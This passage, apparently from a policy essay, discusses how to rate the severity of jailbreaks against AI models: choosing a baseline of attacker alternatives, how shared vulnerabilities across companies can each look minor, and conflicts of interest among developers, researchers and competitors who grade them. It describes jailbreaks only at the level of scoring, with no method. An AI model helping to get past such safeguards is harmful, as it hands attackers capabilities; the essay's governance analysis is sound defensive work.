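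The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025) still described the choice of baseline as an open question. The company policies in the previous section mostly use a fixed date as the baseline, but a severity rating is meant to help a developer decide whether fixing a jailbreak now would hinder an attacker, which depends on the attacker's current alternatives.

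A rating therefore needs a date. The expert's jailbreak in the example starts with a simple total of 6. If someone turns it into software that a novice can run and posts it online, the total rises to 12. If free models can later do the same work without a jailbreak, its capability gain drops to zero and the rating stops at that step. A developer that rated the jailbreak only once would have the wrong rating for most of that time.

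A moving baseline can also make every jailbreak look minor while the overall danger grows. Suppose five companies have equally capable models that are all vulnerable to the same technique. Each company compares its jailbroken model with the other four jailbroken models and finds that it gives attackers no added capability, so none has an urgent reason to fix the vulnerability. Yet if all five fixed it, attackers would lose the capability.

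Whether this happens depends on whether another company's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. Tom's Hardware includes language models with fewer safeguards among the alternatives in its example of an attack that floods a website. If raters generally do this, the least protected model could set the baseline for the whole industry. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold, so this baseline could be far below the best-protected model.

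Raters shouldn't ignore the alternatives completely, because an attacker won't. But they could score a shared weakness twice, comparing it first with the tools available now and then with those that would remain if every affected company fixed it. The second score would show governments and industry bodies which jailbreaks call for a joint response.

### Who does the grading?

Most of the scores require judgement, and the developer will often have the best information, because it can see its own logs, knows which safeguards were on and can run the model without them. It also has a financial interest in a low rating, especially now that a government has taken a model off the market over a jailbreak. Anthropic's rule that raters can raise a total but not lower it limits this conflict only slightly, because a developer that wants a low rating can give low scores to begin with.

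Other raters have interests too. A security researcher may want a higher rating to get a reward or publicity, and a competitor may want one for commercial reasons. Motives can be hard to work out. Axios wondered why Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, would take such a disruptive step against the company. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

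The choice between 0 and 1 for capability gain gives a biased rater the most room. Anthropic's tests imply that the Fable 5 technique deserved a 0, which would have made it CJS-0. An official who thought the technique might extend slightly further could have given it a 1. With a 1, its scores for weaponization and discoverability would have counted in full under Anthropic's draft, and they would have been high, because Anthropic told the administration that the jailbreak was relatively simple. Two reasonable people could have disagreed by one point on one axis and reached very different ratings. The scales would have clarified what the two sides were arguing about in June, but they wouldn't have settled the argument.

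Raters could narrow such disagreements by publishing which other models they compared, what safeguards those models had, and whether they tried the technique on tasks that only the stronger model can do. An outside organisation could also repeat the tests or do the grading itself. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, although the organisation would need access to the models and details of their safeguards.

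The Forum could also test how reliable its framework is before finalising it, by having developers, government testers and independent researchers separately score the same jailbreaks and publishing how far their ratings differ. If developers consistently rated jailbreaks of their own models lower than the other groups did, the Forum would have good reason to have someone else rate them.
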